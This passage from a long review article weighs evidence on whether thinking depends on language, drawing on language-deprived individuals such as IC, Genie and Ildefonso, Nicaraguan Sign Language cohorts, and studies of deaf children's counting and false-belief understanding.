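IC scored roughly 85% on his larger sets, about twice the four homesigners' score when they had time to count. The comparison is slightly unfair to the homesigners, because their score included sets of up to 20, and IC later got both pictures of 27 animals wrong. But the homesigners also made mistakes when they matched chips that stayed in view, and IC made none with stones.

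His year of school is unlikely to explain much by itself. He got little help there, and hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school could count well. Everyday use of money is not a good explanation either, because the homesigners used money too.

The sign lessons are a more likely source of his number knowledge. An hour a day for three years could come to several hundred hours. He had not learned much conversation from them, but number signs and numerals form a short list in a fixed order, which a teacher could teach to a child with very little other language. Hyde and colleagues do not know how he learned his numbers, so this is a guess.

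His finger signs looked much like the homesigners' gestures, but he had learned to count with them and to connect them to written numerals, which he knew well enough to tell that 920 is more than 902. He apparently understood "eight" as one item in a system of numbers, whereas the homesigners seem to have understood it as a row of separate fingers.

So a person can have working number symbols without having a full language. The Pirahã have a full language but no exact number words, and they have trouble reproducing the size of a set from memory. Together, the two cases suggest that number symbols matter more for exact number than the rest of language does. But Hyde and colleagues mention a study in which children in Australia whose languages have few number words did as well on exact number as English-speaking children from the same region.

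IC also had some language besides numbers. In most of his first picture descriptions, he named the things as well as counting them, and he nearly always put the noun before the number. Spelke argues in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017) that children get number concepts from learning nouns, number words and the phrases that combine them, not from counting. IC had a simple version of all three. But the homesigners also had nouns and number gestures, so on Spelke's account their gestures must not have been equivalent to number words.

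### Where IC failed

Hyde and colleagues first gave IC a reorientation task in a 4-by-8-foot room, sometimes with red cloth over one of the short walls. He found the toy on 6 of 8 trials without the cloth and 3 of 4 with it. Using the room's shape alone, he should have chosen the right corner only half the time. But when the blindfold came off, he would look up at the ceiling for a few seconds, then go straight to a corner. He seemed to have found a cue there that the researchers had not intended, so they dropped the task and did not try it with the hearing children.

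Instead, the experimenters arranged four small boxes in a rectangle on the floor of a round room. IC watched one of them put a sweet in a box, then left the room. While he was out, two other experimenters rotated the arrangement and swapped the boxes so that he could not recognize the right one by a scratch. IC then came back and searched for the sweet.

When all four boxes looked the same, he chose correctly on 7 of 8 trials. He was probably lucky, because the rectangle's shape could only narrow the choice to two boxes. In other trials, one box had a different colour and shape. If the sweet was in that box, he always found it. If it was in one of the three plain boxes, he found it once in eight trials. He never chose the odd box on those trials, so he apparently remembered that the sweet was not there and guessed among the others. The hearing children almost never chose wrongly on these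 trials. Hyde and colleagues describe his score of one in eight as below chance, but someone picking at random from four boxes would score that low 37% of the time.

IC also had hardly any signs for where things are. When he saw a picture of a dog to the left of a cat, he named only the two animals. After the experimenter showed him how to sign the arrangement, he tried harder. To describe a cat on top of a dog, he patted his own back, which did not show which animal was on top. Only one of his 16 descriptions of left and right was correct. The hearing children also rarely mentioned left and right at first, but after one prompt they did so every time.

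Hyde and colleagues conclude that without specific words for spatial relations, people have trouble combining a landmark with the shape of a space, a view that other psychologists dispute. IC's results fit this conclusion only loosely, because his most obvious gap was in left and right, and the box task can be solved without either. The three plain boxes stood at different distances from the odd one, so he only had to remember that the sweet was in the box nearest the odd one. The conclusion would explain his failure only if he lacked a way of thinking about spatial relations more generally.

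The map task makes that harder to believe, because IC could use the relations between containers when a map showed them. The experimenter pointed to a circle on a map of three or four buckets, and IC had to put a ball in the matching bucket after the map was out of sight. He did well even when the bucket was plain, and nearly all his mistakes, like the hearing children's, were confusions of left and right. When the buckets formed a triangle, he did about equally well whether or not one of them had a distinctive colour.

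### What one case can establish

IC could count a dozen things. If he really lacked a full language, his case alone shows that counting does not require one. He took the counting and stone tests before he entered the American school, which makes it more likely that he lacked one, but nobody recorded what his earlier sign lessons had taught him.

His failure on the box task is harder to interpret, although it is statistically striking. Hyde and colleagues used a form of t-test designed for comparing one person with a small group:

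t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

Here x is the person's score, m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation, and n is the number of people in the group. The extra 1/n allows for the uncertainty in a mean based on so few people. On the hard version of the box task, IC scored 12.5%. Three of the four hearing children got all 12 trials right and the other got 11, which gives a mean of 97.9%, a standard deviation of 4.17 and t = −18.3. The t value is so large partly because the hearing children's scores varied so little, but the difference is obvious without the test. The result shows that IC was very unusual for a child of his age, but not that language was the reason.

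Brain damage is one alternative explanation, since he reportedly once had meningitis. His only brain scan covered the ears and the hearing pathways as far as the brainstem. A neurological examination found nothing wrong, and seven months after the experiments he scored in the average range on several puzzles that need little language. But he scored well below normal at copying a complicated drawing and redrawing it from memory. Hyde and colleagues suggest that his limited language may have affected these scores too. It is also possible that he failed the box task because he had trouble holding a complicated arrangement in mind.

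IC was learning ASL quickly, and by the time of the psychological tests his family said he had forgotten his home signs. Improvement on the box task once he could sign "left", "right" and "next to" would have been better evidence that language made the difference, though he would also have been older and had more schooling. Hyde and colleagues do not report retesting him.

### Genie, Chelsea and Ildefonso

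The best-known case of language deprivation is Genie, a hearing child born in California in 1957. Her father began keeping her in a locked room when she was about 20 months old. He strapped her to a child's toilet or tied her in a crib, gave her too little food and forbade anyone to interact with her. The authorities took over her care when she was 13. She learned some English with intensive teaching, but her grammar remained poor.

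The linguist Susan Curtiss tested that grammar in detail. In one test Genie saw a picture and had to answer either "Who is the girl pulling?" or "Who is pulling the girl?" She usually could not respond at all, although she could answer "Monday" to an everyday question about when Curtiss was coming. These results can't show what a lack of language does by itself, because Genie had also been deprived of food, movement, affection and almost anything to see or do, and she may have had a disability from birth. IC and the Nicaraguan homesigners grew up among family and friends, so their results are much easier to interpret.

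Chelsea, a woman from rural northern California, first heard speech clearly at 32. According to *Wild and isolated children and the critical age issue for language learning*, her family thought she was deaf, but professionals at first diagnosed an intellectual disability, and she received no language teaching. When she was 32, a proper test showed that she was only partly deaf, and hearing aids let her hear speech fairly normally. She learned a large vocabulary, but her sentences seemed to have no word order. She grew up in a loving home, so abuse can't explain this, and her case is better evidence than Genie's that grammar is hard to learn late. However, it doesn't show whether someone can count or understand beliefs without a language.

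Ildefonso's case comes closest to describing thought without language, but the evidence is anecdotal. He was a deaf Mexican immigrant whose hearing parents could not teach him to sign. Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, met him in a college class when he was 27 and later wrote a book about him. In an interview with Works and Conversations, Schaller recalls that he copied every sign she made without realising that signs meant anything. She stopped addressing him and instead pretended to teach an imaginary pupil, miming a cat, signing "cat" and writing the word on the board. After many days he suddenly understood, pointed at everything in the room to learn its name, and then wept.

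He did learn to sign, though he gets lost when a sentence refers to too many different times. He can use dates, but he prefers to say that something happened in winter or around Christmas. Schaller does not think this reflects a cognitive problem, since he had followed the sun and the seasons for 27 years. She reports no formal tests of his memory, number skills or understanding of other people, before or after he learned to sign. He may also have had some means of communication before then, as he told Schaller that he used to be able to talk with deaf friends who had no language. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010) suggests that adults without language may be less rare than most people assume, and Schaller believes there are hundreds in California.

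Ildefonso did not know that sound existed. According to Schaller, he thought that other people understood each other by watching lips, and that he was too stupid to see how. That is a fairly sophisticated theory about what other people know, and he would have formed it without a shared language. It would be important evidence if someone had recorded it at the time, but Schaller could only have learned of it once he had a language to describe it in. By then he might have been reinterpreting his past. He has told her that he now thinks differently and can't remember how he used to think.

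## Nicaraguan signers who learned earlier and later forms of one language

IC and Ildefonso differed from other people in so many ways that we can't attribute their difficulties to language alone. Two cohorts of signers in Managua allow a fairer comparison, because both started learning Nicaraguan Sign Language (NSL) at similar ages but the second learned a richer form of it.

The comparison works only if the older signers have not learned the later forms of the language. *The Emergence of Natural Language Quantification* (Kocab, 2022) puts the initial group at 50 signers and describes how each new wave of children made the language more complex. Adults apparently did not pick up these additions, according to earlier research by Kocab and colleagues on how NSL signers talk about time. First-cohort signers therefore still use something close to the language of their childhood, and researchers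 can compare two stages of NSL by testing living people.

One of the additions is that younger signers tend to split a movement into two signs. A gesture for something rolling downhill usually shows the rolling and the descent together, but these signers show one and then the other, which lets them reuse each sign in other combinations. *Signposts to the Essence of Language* (2004) treats this kind of splitting and recombining as a basic property of language. The second cohort also had more signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", and a more consistent way of showing left and right. These two changes matter more for the experiments.

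### Verbs for thinking and the false-belief test

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested adults and adolescents from both cohorts. They asked participants to describe short videos designed to bring up various states of mind, to see which mental-state signs the participants used.

The false-belief test used pictures, so participants did not have to understand or produce any sentences about beliefs. Scientific American's *Ability to Guess Others' Thoughts Tied to Language Proficiency* describes one story in which two boys put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses whether the story ends with the first boy coming back and looking under the bed or in the new place. In another story, someone swaps a woman's drink for a vase of flowers while she is reading, and she drinks from the vase.

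The first-cohort adults used few mental-state signs and did not show an understanding of false belief. The Transmitter reports that everyone who passed the false-belief test used such signs and belonged to the second cohort. The first cohort were roughly ten years older, so they had spent longer living and working among other people. They had also been signing for longer, but neither kind of experience had been enough for them to pass.

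Two years later, Pyers and Senghas retested most of the same people. By then, many of the first cohort had learned more signs for mental states, and those whose language had developed also did better on the false-belief test. This is stronger evidence than the original difference between the cohorts, because a lasting difference between the two groups, such as a worse start at school, can't explain why some members of the first cohort improved. The result also shows that adults can improve on such tests even if they did not learn the relevant words as children.

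Practice might have helped, since the participants had taken the test before, but it should have helped them whether or not they had learned new verbs. It is harder to rule out that some signers had begun to spend more time with other deaf people, and that this improved both their vocabulary and their understanding of false beliefs. They might also have understood false beliefs first and then found a use for verbs like "think". Both changes happened within the same two years, so two rounds of testing cannot fully establish which came first.

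Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language, over and above social experience, drives the development of a mature understanding of other minds. De Villiers and de Villiers report that language-delayed deaf children do badly even on tests that need very few words, and infer that children need language to develop the reasoning, not just to follow the instructions. But the retest doesn't show whether the first-cohort signers needed the new verbs to learn how beliefs work or used them to talk themselves through each story.

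### The same signers a decade later

This improvement did not appear on every test. Gagne and Coppola gave their cookie and matchbox tests to six first-cohort signers. Five of them had taken the same kind of test about ten years earlier, in other research by Pyers, and they had not improved since.

Gagne and Coppola think the language these signers were exposed to as children explains the result. They contrast the signers with late learners of Australian Sign Language, who did improve as adults and had joined a community whose language already had many verbs such as "believe" and "know". They also point out that the earlier gains on the picture test were incomplete and did not extend to every kind of false-belief test.

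The five signers' results fit Pyers and Senghas's account quite well if they had not learned new mental-state verbs. But many in their cohort had learned them, and if these five had too, the verbs were not enough for them to pass the cookie and matchbox tests. The tests also differ. In the picture test, participants can see the whole story, while in the cookie test they have to make a prediction about a real person soon after discovering the trick themselves. Half of the hearing Spanish speakers also failed the cookie test, so a signer could understand false belief reasonably well and still not apply that understanding there.

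### Learning the same language early or late

The Managua comparison varies the language and holds the starting age roughly constant. *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (Morgan and Kegl, 2006) compares people who learned much the same language at different ages. It tested 22 deaf people aged 7 to 39 at a school in Bluefields, on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. All of them had learned NSL there from fluent adult signers, starting at ages from five to 33.

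The false-belief test used four picture stories, including the one about the boy who has hooked a boot and thinks it is a fish. The participant covered the character's eyes with a hand while a flap came up to reveal the object, which made it clear that the character could not see it. After closing the flap, the participant chose one of four pictures to go in the character's thought bubble. The character was right about the object in two of the stories and wrong in the other two.

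Everyone got the two true-belief stories right, so they understood thought bubbles and the rules of the test. Ten of the 11 people who started signing by age ten also got both false-belief stories right, compared with four of the 11 who started later. If starting age made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the early learners would occur about 1% of the time. Guessing can't explain the scores either, because each person got both false-belief stories right or both wrong.

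The late learners were 24 years old on average, ten years older than the early learners, so the group with more life experience again did worse. Years of signing did not predict who passed.

Morgan and Kegl describe ten as a crucial age, but their individual scores do not show a sharp break there.

| Age at first access to NSL | People | Passed false-belief test | Average score for retelling a cartoon (out of 8) |
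|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 9 | 9 | 6.9 |
| 9–14 | 8 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 17–33 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |

All nine people who had started by the age of eight passed. Among those who started between nine and 14, the person who started at ten and all three who started at 14 passed, while those who started at nine, 12 and 13 failed. The only person in the last row who passed was a 35-year-old who had first learned to sign at 29. Morgan and Kegl took the dividing line from research on how well people learn grammar at different ages, not from these results. The scores are better evidence that an early start helps than that something specific changes at ten.

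The last column comes from a second task, in which participants watched a 90-second cartoon without words and retold it to a fluent signer. In the cartoon, a rich woman drops a bundle of banknotes, and a man called Mr Koumal argues with himself, as an angel and a devil, about whether to keep it. Meanwhile, a beggar takes the money without him noticing. Five fluent signers from Managua had all mentioned the same eight mental states, such as the devil's wish to keep the money, when they retold the story. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of these eight each participant conveyed. Mental states conveyed through facial expressions or acting out also counted if the participant added something to what the cartoon had shown.

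On this task the late learners averaged 5.6 and the early learners 6.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five of the eight people who had failed the false-belief test conveyed six or seven of the mental states. But only three of the eight conveyed that the woman did not know she had dropped the money, and only two conveyed the beggar's deception. Ten of the 14 people who had passed the test conveyed both.

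People who learn a language late can therefore apparently talk about what others want, decide and intend, but have more trouble when someone doesn't know something or is mistaken. An observer can often tell what a person wants from what they do, but a mistaken belief is harder to see because the person is acting on something that isn't true. The retelling is an imprecise measure, though, since someone can describe a character's puzzled behaviour without working out what the character believes.

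Morgan and Kegl knew these people well, and report that those who failed the test talked every day with those who passed about their beliefs, desires and thoughts. They do not think anyone in the group entirely lacked an understanding of other minds. Begby goes further and argues that the usual conclusion from such tests is broadly inconsistent with what else is known about language-delayed deaf people. This is a good objection to describing them as unable to understand other minds, but it does not explain why starting age made so much difference on a test with so few words.

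No standard test existed for measuring the Bluefields signers' fluency, so Morgan and Kegl relied on teachers' judgments and on the complexity of the retellings, which were similar in the two groups. Some late learners may have signed less fluently than these measures suggest. The results still fit well with those from Managua. People seem to do best on false-belief tests if they learned a developed language early, and can do worse if they learned one late or learned an undeveloped one early.

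### Finding a corner in a room

In 2010, Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues studied spatial thinking in the two cohorts. In most sign languages, signers show where things are by where they place their hands, usually showing left and right from their own point of view. The first cohort had not settled on a convention for this, so a signer's description could leave it unclear which object was on which side. The second cohort had more definite conventions.

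The participants, by then adults, did two tasks that involved finding a token in a corner. In the first, a reorientation task, the token was in a corner of a small room with one red wall, and participants no longer knew which way they were facing. In the second, the token was in a corner of a tabletop model of a room, which the experimenter rotated while participants were blindfolded but still knew which way they were facing. Remembering that the token was "left of the red wall" would solve both tasks.

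The second cohort, who were younger, did better on both tasks. Jennie Pyers, who led the research, says in Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010) that they did as well as the average college undergraduate. The first cohort did significantly worse, though better than children. The two groups were equally good at remembering things and understanding the tasks, according to National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, so the first cohort had not simply forgotten where the token was.

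Pyers and colleagues also measured how consistently each person signed about space. People who more consistently marked left and right did better at finding the token after being turned around. People who more consistently indicated the reference object (the table, when the cat is on the table) did better with the rotated model. In Drake (2010), *Shusterman's Study Featured in National Academy of Sciences Publication*, Shusterman attributes the finding to specific aspects of spatial language rather than to language in general.

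Each of the two features of signing correlated with success on a different task. This helps the researchers' case, because if the second cohort had simply been better educated or quicker at tests, we would expect both features to correlate with success on both tasks. But the group was so small that different scores from one or two people could change the correlations a lot, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

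In Turkey, by contrast, deaf people who had learned to sign late remembered left–right arrangements as accurately as native signers did, and how they had described the arrangements did not predict how well they remembered them (*Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language*, 2022). Recognising a picture is easier than finding a corner after being spun around, and Turkish Sign Language is an established language, so this doesn't contradict the Nicaraguan result. But it makes a general effect of better spatial signing on spatial thinking less likely.

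### Does language join a room's shape to a landmark?

The room task came out of a larger theory. Cheng, a psychologist, let rats find food hidden in a rectangular box whose corners each had a different pattern and smell, then removed the rats and disoriented them. Back in the box, they searched both the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, even though the patterns and smells distinguished the two. Hermer and Spelke (1996) proposed that rats and young children both find their bearings with a mental process that uses only the shape of their surroundings.

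Spelke explains adults' success by proposing that language combines information from the separate processes. Anyone who knows the words and the grammar can build a phrase such as "left of the red wall", even for a room they have never seen. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and colleagues (1999) developed this idea and tested it by giving adults a verbal task to do while they searched. They suggest that other mammals may need hundreds of trials to learn a combination that people learn in a few.

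Two well-known findings count against the theory. Young children use the coloured wall when the room is larger, although their language is the same in both rooms. Various animals can also learn to find the correct corner using both its shape and its markings. Critics such as the psychologist Nora Newcombe argue instead that people and animals weigh all available cues by how useful they are. A distant wall is a better guide to direction than a near one, which would explain why room size matters.

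Spelke and her colleagues reply that people can use a landmark without using it to work out which way they are facing. Lee, Shusterman and Spelke (2006) hid a sticker in one of three containers, a cylinder and two identical boxes, and then disoriented the 12 young children they were testing. When the sticker was in the cylinder, the children went straight to it 94% of the time. When it was in one of the boxes, they chose the correct box 42% of the time and the wrong box 50%. They could have told the boxes apart by which side of the cylinder each was on, but they apparently used the cylinder only as a marker for what was in it. IC, at 13, had shown much the same pattern with his four boxes.

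Lee and Spelke (2010) give a similar reply about Cheng's trained rats, which did learn to end up at the correct corner. The rats first set off towards one of the two corners with the right shape, and only then checked the markings, turning round if they were wrong. They used shape and markings one after the other, without combining them into a single idea of where the food was.

This account of the rats is reasonable, but it weakens the claim about language. If an animal can reach the correct corner in two steps, so can a person, and language is not necessary for solving the task. The remaining claim is that language makes the solution quicker and easier to transfer to a new place.

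Words may also help in a simpler way than the theory describes. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) gave four-year-olds verbal hints in a small room with one red wall. The children searched much better after the experimenter said she was hiding the sticker at the red wall. They also did better when she told them the red wall could help them find the sticker, without saying where it was. Calling the wall pretty did not help. So the children could already use the wall but needed to learn that it was relevant. Signers who have spent years describing scenes that contain a reference object may likewise be more inclined to notice one, even if they don't think of a phrase about left and right while searching.

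The first cohort's mistakes also fit Spelke's theory poorly. The theory predicts that someone who lacks the language to combine the two cues will fall back on the room's shape, as rats and small children do, and err mainly by choosing the diagonally opposite corner. National Geographic reports that the signers' mistakes were spread evenly over all three wrong corners. The signers also took a long time and said the task was very hard, whereas children answer quickly. They were apparently trying to reason their way to the answer and sometimes failing, instead of relying on the room's shape. Their difficulty may well have to do with language, but not in the way the theory describes.

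### Other differences between the cohorts

Whether a deaf child entered the school in 1979 or 1988 depended on when the child was born, so the second cohort is unlikely to have started out with more talent for reasoning about space or beliefs. This makes the direction of cause clearer than in most research on language and thought. Gentner and colleagues warn that children with better spatial language may have better spatial skills simply because they are more mature or experienced, but in Managua the more mature and experienced group scored lower.

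But the cohorts, ten years apart, differed in more than language. The second cohort had older deaf people to talk to and watch, while the first had only one another. Teaching may also have improved during the 1980s. Children in the second cohort therefore had both better conversation and a better language, and comparing the cohorts cannot separate the effects of the two. The first cohort's gains on the picture test count against the idea that performance was settled entirely at school, but the room tasks had no equivalent follow-up.

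The samples are small, and more studies of the same people will not entirely fix that. The first cohort began with about 50 signers, and several of them have taken part in multiple experiments. If those signers are unusual in some way, that will affect each study, and the matching results will look like confirmation.

People can also have a concept before their language has a good way to express it. Kocab and colleagues found that first-cohort signers could describe events that followed one another, but had trouble conveying more complicated timing, such as one event happening during another. Younger signers could convey it. Yet when the task required no signing, the first-cohort signers could tell the different kinds of timing apart. So the cohorts differ in how well they can express timing, but not obviously in how well they understand it. For false beliefs and finding a corner, the cohorts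 differ even in tasks that require no signing.

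## Deaf children compared by when they gained access to language

Most deaf children in wealthy countries learn a first language, but some have access to one from birth and others only two or three years later. They are much easier to find than adult homesigners or first-cohort signers, so researchers can test dozens or hundreds of them. But the effects of late access are likely to be smaller in these children, because a child who starts learning a language at two has missed far less language exposure than a homesigner.

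To learn how late access to language affects children, researchers have to separate its effects from those of using speech or sign. Quam and colleagues did this with four groups of children, none of whom had a known additional disability.

| Group | Children | Hearing | Average age at first access | Average family status (3–66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early English | 57 | Hearing | Birth | 54 |
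| Early ASL | 27 | Deaf | Birth | 49 |
| Later English | 41 | Deaf | 2 years | 50 |
| Later ASL | 28 | Deaf | 3½ years | 37 |

The last column shows a score based on the parents' education and occupations. If late access makes a task harder, both later groups should struggle with it and both early groups should not. Much of the argument depends on the 27 deaf children who had signed from birth.

The ages at first access are approximate. Quam and colleagues dated access to spoken English from when a child got a hearing aid or implant, and access to ASL from when a child entered a signing programme. Some children may have picked up a little language before then, and a device does not give full access to speech.

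### How children learn to count

Many young children can recite the count list (the number words in order) before they know what the words mean. One child in the Later ASL group could sign the numbers up to 20 but could not reliably hand over more than three toy fish.

In the Give-a-Number task, children typically learn to give one, then two, then three. After that, they stop learning number words one at a time and can soon give any number they can count to, which means they have grasped the cardinal principle.

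The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed an explanation of this last step. Children can keep track of up to three things without language, so they can learn "one", "two" and "three" by connecting each word with sets they can already tell apart. They then notice that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. If this pattern continues, "four" must mean one more than three, "five" one more than four, and so on.

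This would let children understand exact numbers even for sets they can't tell apart by looking. A child who knows the pattern can count ten things and work out that this is one more than nine. On this account, a child needs a list of words in a fixed order and practice using it with real objects. The rest of language matters less, except that children usually learn the list by talking with people. Researchers still dispute whether children take the last step this way.

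### Counting and time with language

If children learn to count from the language around them, those who gain access to it late should also learn to count late. Santos, Brownell and colleagues (2023), in *Language experience matters for the emergence of early numerical concepts*, tested 14 deaf and 46 hearing children aged three to six, all of whom used spoken English. The two groups had the same average age. On average, the hearing children could reliably give sets of up to 5.2 objects, and the deaf children up to 4.1.

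Santos and colleagues then accounted for each child's "hearing age", the time since the child first had access to speech. A 40-month-old deaf child who got hearing aids at 10 months has a hearing age of 30 months. For a hearing child, hearing age equals actual age.

They used a standard statistical model, which in simplified form is:

score = a + b × age + c × group

Here group is 1 for deaf children and 0 for hearing children, so c is the gap between deaf and hearing children of the same age. With actual age in the model, the gap in number knowledge was −0.26 in standardised units. With hearing age instead, it was 0.02, which is close to zero. The deaf children were therefore about as far behind as expected from the time they had spent without access to speech. For example, a deaf four-year-old who got hearing aids at one did about as well as a hearing three-year-old.

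The first study had only 14 deaf children, so the team repeated it with 45 deaf and 44 hearing children. In *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities*, Santos, Brownell and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in number knowledge shrank from −0.39 to −0.11 when they used hearing age. A gap of −0.11 could easily be due to chance, but the data favoured no gap by only about three to one. The team also compared 21 deaf children with 21 hearing children whose hearing ages were within a month of theirs, and again found no reliable difference in number knowledge.

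The results for approximate number were less clear. Children in both studies saw two sets of dots and were asked which had more. The deaf children did worse for their age, but the average gap disappeared when the comparison used hearing age instead. In the larger study, however, the deaf children's scores rose more slowly with hearing age, so time with language did not explain all of the difference. Some children may also have had trouble understanding the question. In the 2023 study, children who understood the word "more" better also did better with the dots, although most of those who failed the test of "more" still scored above chance on the dots.

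In both studies, the vocabulary gap remained even among children with the same hearing age. Santos and colleagues conclude that access to language explains the deaf children's delay in number better than vocabulary does. It would be strange if the language a child had learned made no difference, and a team led by Anna Shusterman found in 2022 that vocabulary accounted for the whole gap in number knowledge. Santos and colleagues relied on parents' reports of which words their children knew, which may be less accurate than testing the children.

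Most of the deaf children had missed language in their first year or two, before anyone would expect them to count. This matters later, possibly because parents adjust their speech to the words a child knows. If a deaf child's vocabulary grows later, the parents may also start talking about numbers later. This could happen even if the early months have no special effect on number skills.

### Keeping track of two or three things

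Quam and colleagues expected late access to language not to affect how well children track very small sets, because infants and many animals can keep track of up to three things. They tested this with a wooden elephant's head called Mr Elephant. The experimenter lined up small balls, called "peanuts", on top of the head and dropped them in one at a time. Either all of them rolled out of the trunk or one stayed inside. The child had to decide whether to tell Mr Elephant "good job" or help him sneeze out the last peanut.

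Only two trials used small sets. In one, two balls went in and two came out, and in the other, three went in and two came out. Quam and colleagues counted a child as successful only if both answers were right. A child who guessed both times would succeed a quarter of the time.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, early learners did better than late learners. Whether a child used English or ASL made no detectable difference. After adjusting for family status, age and modality, early learners' odds of success were 2.58 times those of late learners. If half of a group of late learners succeeded, about 72% of similar early learners would. The true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 5.3.

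Children who knew the cardinal principle also had 5.8 times the odds of success of other children, and early access still helped after Quam and colleagues controlled for this knowledge. How far a child could recite the count list made no difference. Knowing what "three" means might help a child remember three balls as a single fact. But children who are good at keeping track of small sets might learn the cardinal principle sooner, and Quam and colleagues tested each child at only one point in time, so they cannot tell which came first.

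Because the finding is surprising, other explanations need to be ruled out. In an earlier study, 17 hearing children did almost perfectly on the small sets, including those who did not yet know the cardinal principle. But those children had just played similar number games, and the experimenter had pointed to the balls at the start of each trial. In the newer study, Quam and colleagues excluded children who clearly did not understand the instructions, such as those who answered "sneeze" every time, but some of the remaining late learners may still have been partly confused.

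Memory may be a bigger part of the explanation. The balls went in one by one and disappeared, so a child had to remember how many there had been while watching them come out. Adult homesigners, who do well with small sets they can see, also make more mistakes when the objects are hidden.

A game in the larger study by Santos and colleagues makes a general problem with small sets less likely. The experimenter stamped four petals on a flower, two spots on a cheetah or three spikes on a dinosaur, and the child had to copy her exactly. The deaf children averaged 1.70 correct out of three and the hearing children 1.74. Neither score is high, but late access did not seem to matter. Late access may make it harder to remember a few hidden things but not to tell two from three.

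### When deaf children pass false-belief tests

Researchers have compared early and late learners on false-belief tests since the 1990s. According to Meristo and Surian, this work began when Peterson and Siegal tested 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both versions of a changed-location test, which hearing children usually pass at four or five. The two children with deaf signing parents did well.

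Peterson and Siegal then tested 59 more deaf children on three false-belief tasks. Native signers passed an average of 2.7 tasks and late signers 1.4. Deaf children who could hear well enough to talk with their families passed 2.2, and hearing preschoolers 2.5. The late signers were about nine years old and the hearing children only four and a half.

In a larger study, *Language and theory of mind*, Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007) tested 176 deaf children aged roughly four to eight on false belief, knowledge and language. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed whether they used spoken English or ASL. Those who had learned ASL from birth did about as well as hearing children. Late access to language, rather than deafness or the use of sign, explains this pattern.

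The delay usually shrinks with age. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues found that, among deaf children aged four to 16, those aged 13 to 16 were significantly more likely to pass than younger ones. In a Polish study of 270 deaf children, the share who could work out what one character thought another believed rose from 38% to 63% between the ages of seven and a half and nine and a half. Among hearing children it rose from 57% to 81%, so the deaf children improved but did not catch up.

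Children who get implants very early may have little delay. One study compared 25 hearing children with 25 deaf children who began using implants between six and 18 months of age. Sixty-eight per cent of the hearing children and 60% of the deaf children passed a changed-location test, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups' language skills were also similar. But the study did not use the usual control questions, so some children may have passed by guessing.

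### Sentences, words or conversation

Late learners miss conversation about people's minds, words for mental states, and sentences such as "she thinks that it is a fish". Children usually get all three together, so it is hard to tell which matters for understanding false beliefs.

Both tests and training support the theory about sentence forms. De Villiers and de Villiers report that deaf children who understood these forms better did better on false-belief tests, even tests designed to need very few words. But vocabulary also predicted their scores. In an American training study, children who had all failed a changed-location test practised these forms for 15 to 18 weeks. Eight of 12 then passed the test.

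A French study trained 21 deaf children on sentences about what people said rather than what they thought. This is a better test of the theory because these sentences could teach the grammar without teaching verbs for mental states. The children improved at both the sentences and the false-belief tests. But both studies compared the same children before and after training, so some of the improvement could have come from growing older or taking the tests again.

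Deaf children aged five to 13 also improved after a six-week programme that used cartoon thought bubbles to teach them about thoughts. Their average score on three false-belief questions rose from 1.15 to 2.08, while children in the control groups improved little or not at all. So although grammar practice may help, it is probably not the only way to learn about false beliefs. Because the teachers used language, the programme does not show that children can learn this without it.

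The strongest evidence that mental-state words matter comes from Nicaragua, where signers who learned more of them went on to do better on a false-belief test. The effect of these words is hard to separate from that of vocabulary in general, but a large vocabulary is not enough. A Swedish study tested 16 children with cochlear implants who understood about as many words as hearing children of the same age. The hearing children answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 42% for children who received implants early and 21% for those who received them later. Some of the children with implants may have scored low because they lost track of the story, since the researchers gave no points to a child who failed the control questions.

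Missed conversation may explain this, since these children spent their first years unable to follow much of what people around them said. Even with implants, children have trouble overhearing other people's conversations. Evidence for this view comes from 61 deaf children in Estonia and Sweden, who took eight tests of how well they understood other people's minds. Some attended bilingual schools that used sign and speech, while others attended schools that taught only through speech.

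| Group | Children | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing children | 26 | 82% |
| Native signers, bilingual school | 11 | 82% |
| Native signers, speech-only school | 13 | 56% |
| Late signers, bilingual school in Estonia | 16 | 56% |
| Late signers, bilingual school in Sweden | 21 | 62% |

The native signers in speech-only schools had signed at home since birth, and their teachers considered them fluent, but they did no better than the late signers. Late access to language cannot explain their low scores, and missing grammar probably can't either. They may have had too few chances at school to talk about other people's thoughts. But the children were not randomly assigned to schools, so the schools may have differed in other ways, and the groups of native signers were small.

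Conversation fits more of the evidence than words or sentence forms alone, partly because it is a broader explanation. Conversation gives children practice with both, so a study that supports either explanation can usually support conversation too. This explanation also doesn't specify what children learn from conversation. Meristo and Surian suggest that it might help them build the concept of a belief, bring out an understanding they were born with, or give them practice in using it. Conversation might also just teach them what the experimenter's question means.

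### Do these tests show a lack of understanding?

Begby doubts that language-delayed deaf people have a serious problem with understanding minds. The argument begins with how they behave outside the laboratory. Someone who sees you looking for your glasses, and tells you that you left the room wearing them and came back without them, must have noticed that you don't know something they know. Homesigners also communicate with other people's knowledge in mind. They make sure that someone is looking before they gesture, and if the person doesn't understand, they repeat or change the gesture.

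Psychologists often say that understanding minds is essential for communication and close relationships, yet the same researchers describe the deaf people they study as sociable and free of special social problems. Begby argues that these claims conflict. If people who fail tests of this ability have normal social lives, then either the tests misrepresent their ability or the ability matters much less than psychologists claim.

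Begby also finds disagreements between the studies. In Peterson and Siegal's first study, 35% of the deaf children passed, while 10 of the 11 early learners in Morgan and Kegl's study did, though many of the participants in the two studies were of similar ages. Pyers and Senghas linked success to words for mental states, but Morgan and Kegl found that people who failed talked about beliefs and wishes about as much as those who passed. Half of the unschooled hearing adults in Gagne and Coppola's study failed the cookie test, which Begby takes as a sign that the test was flawed. Begby suggests that the apparent pattern across studies may be just noise.

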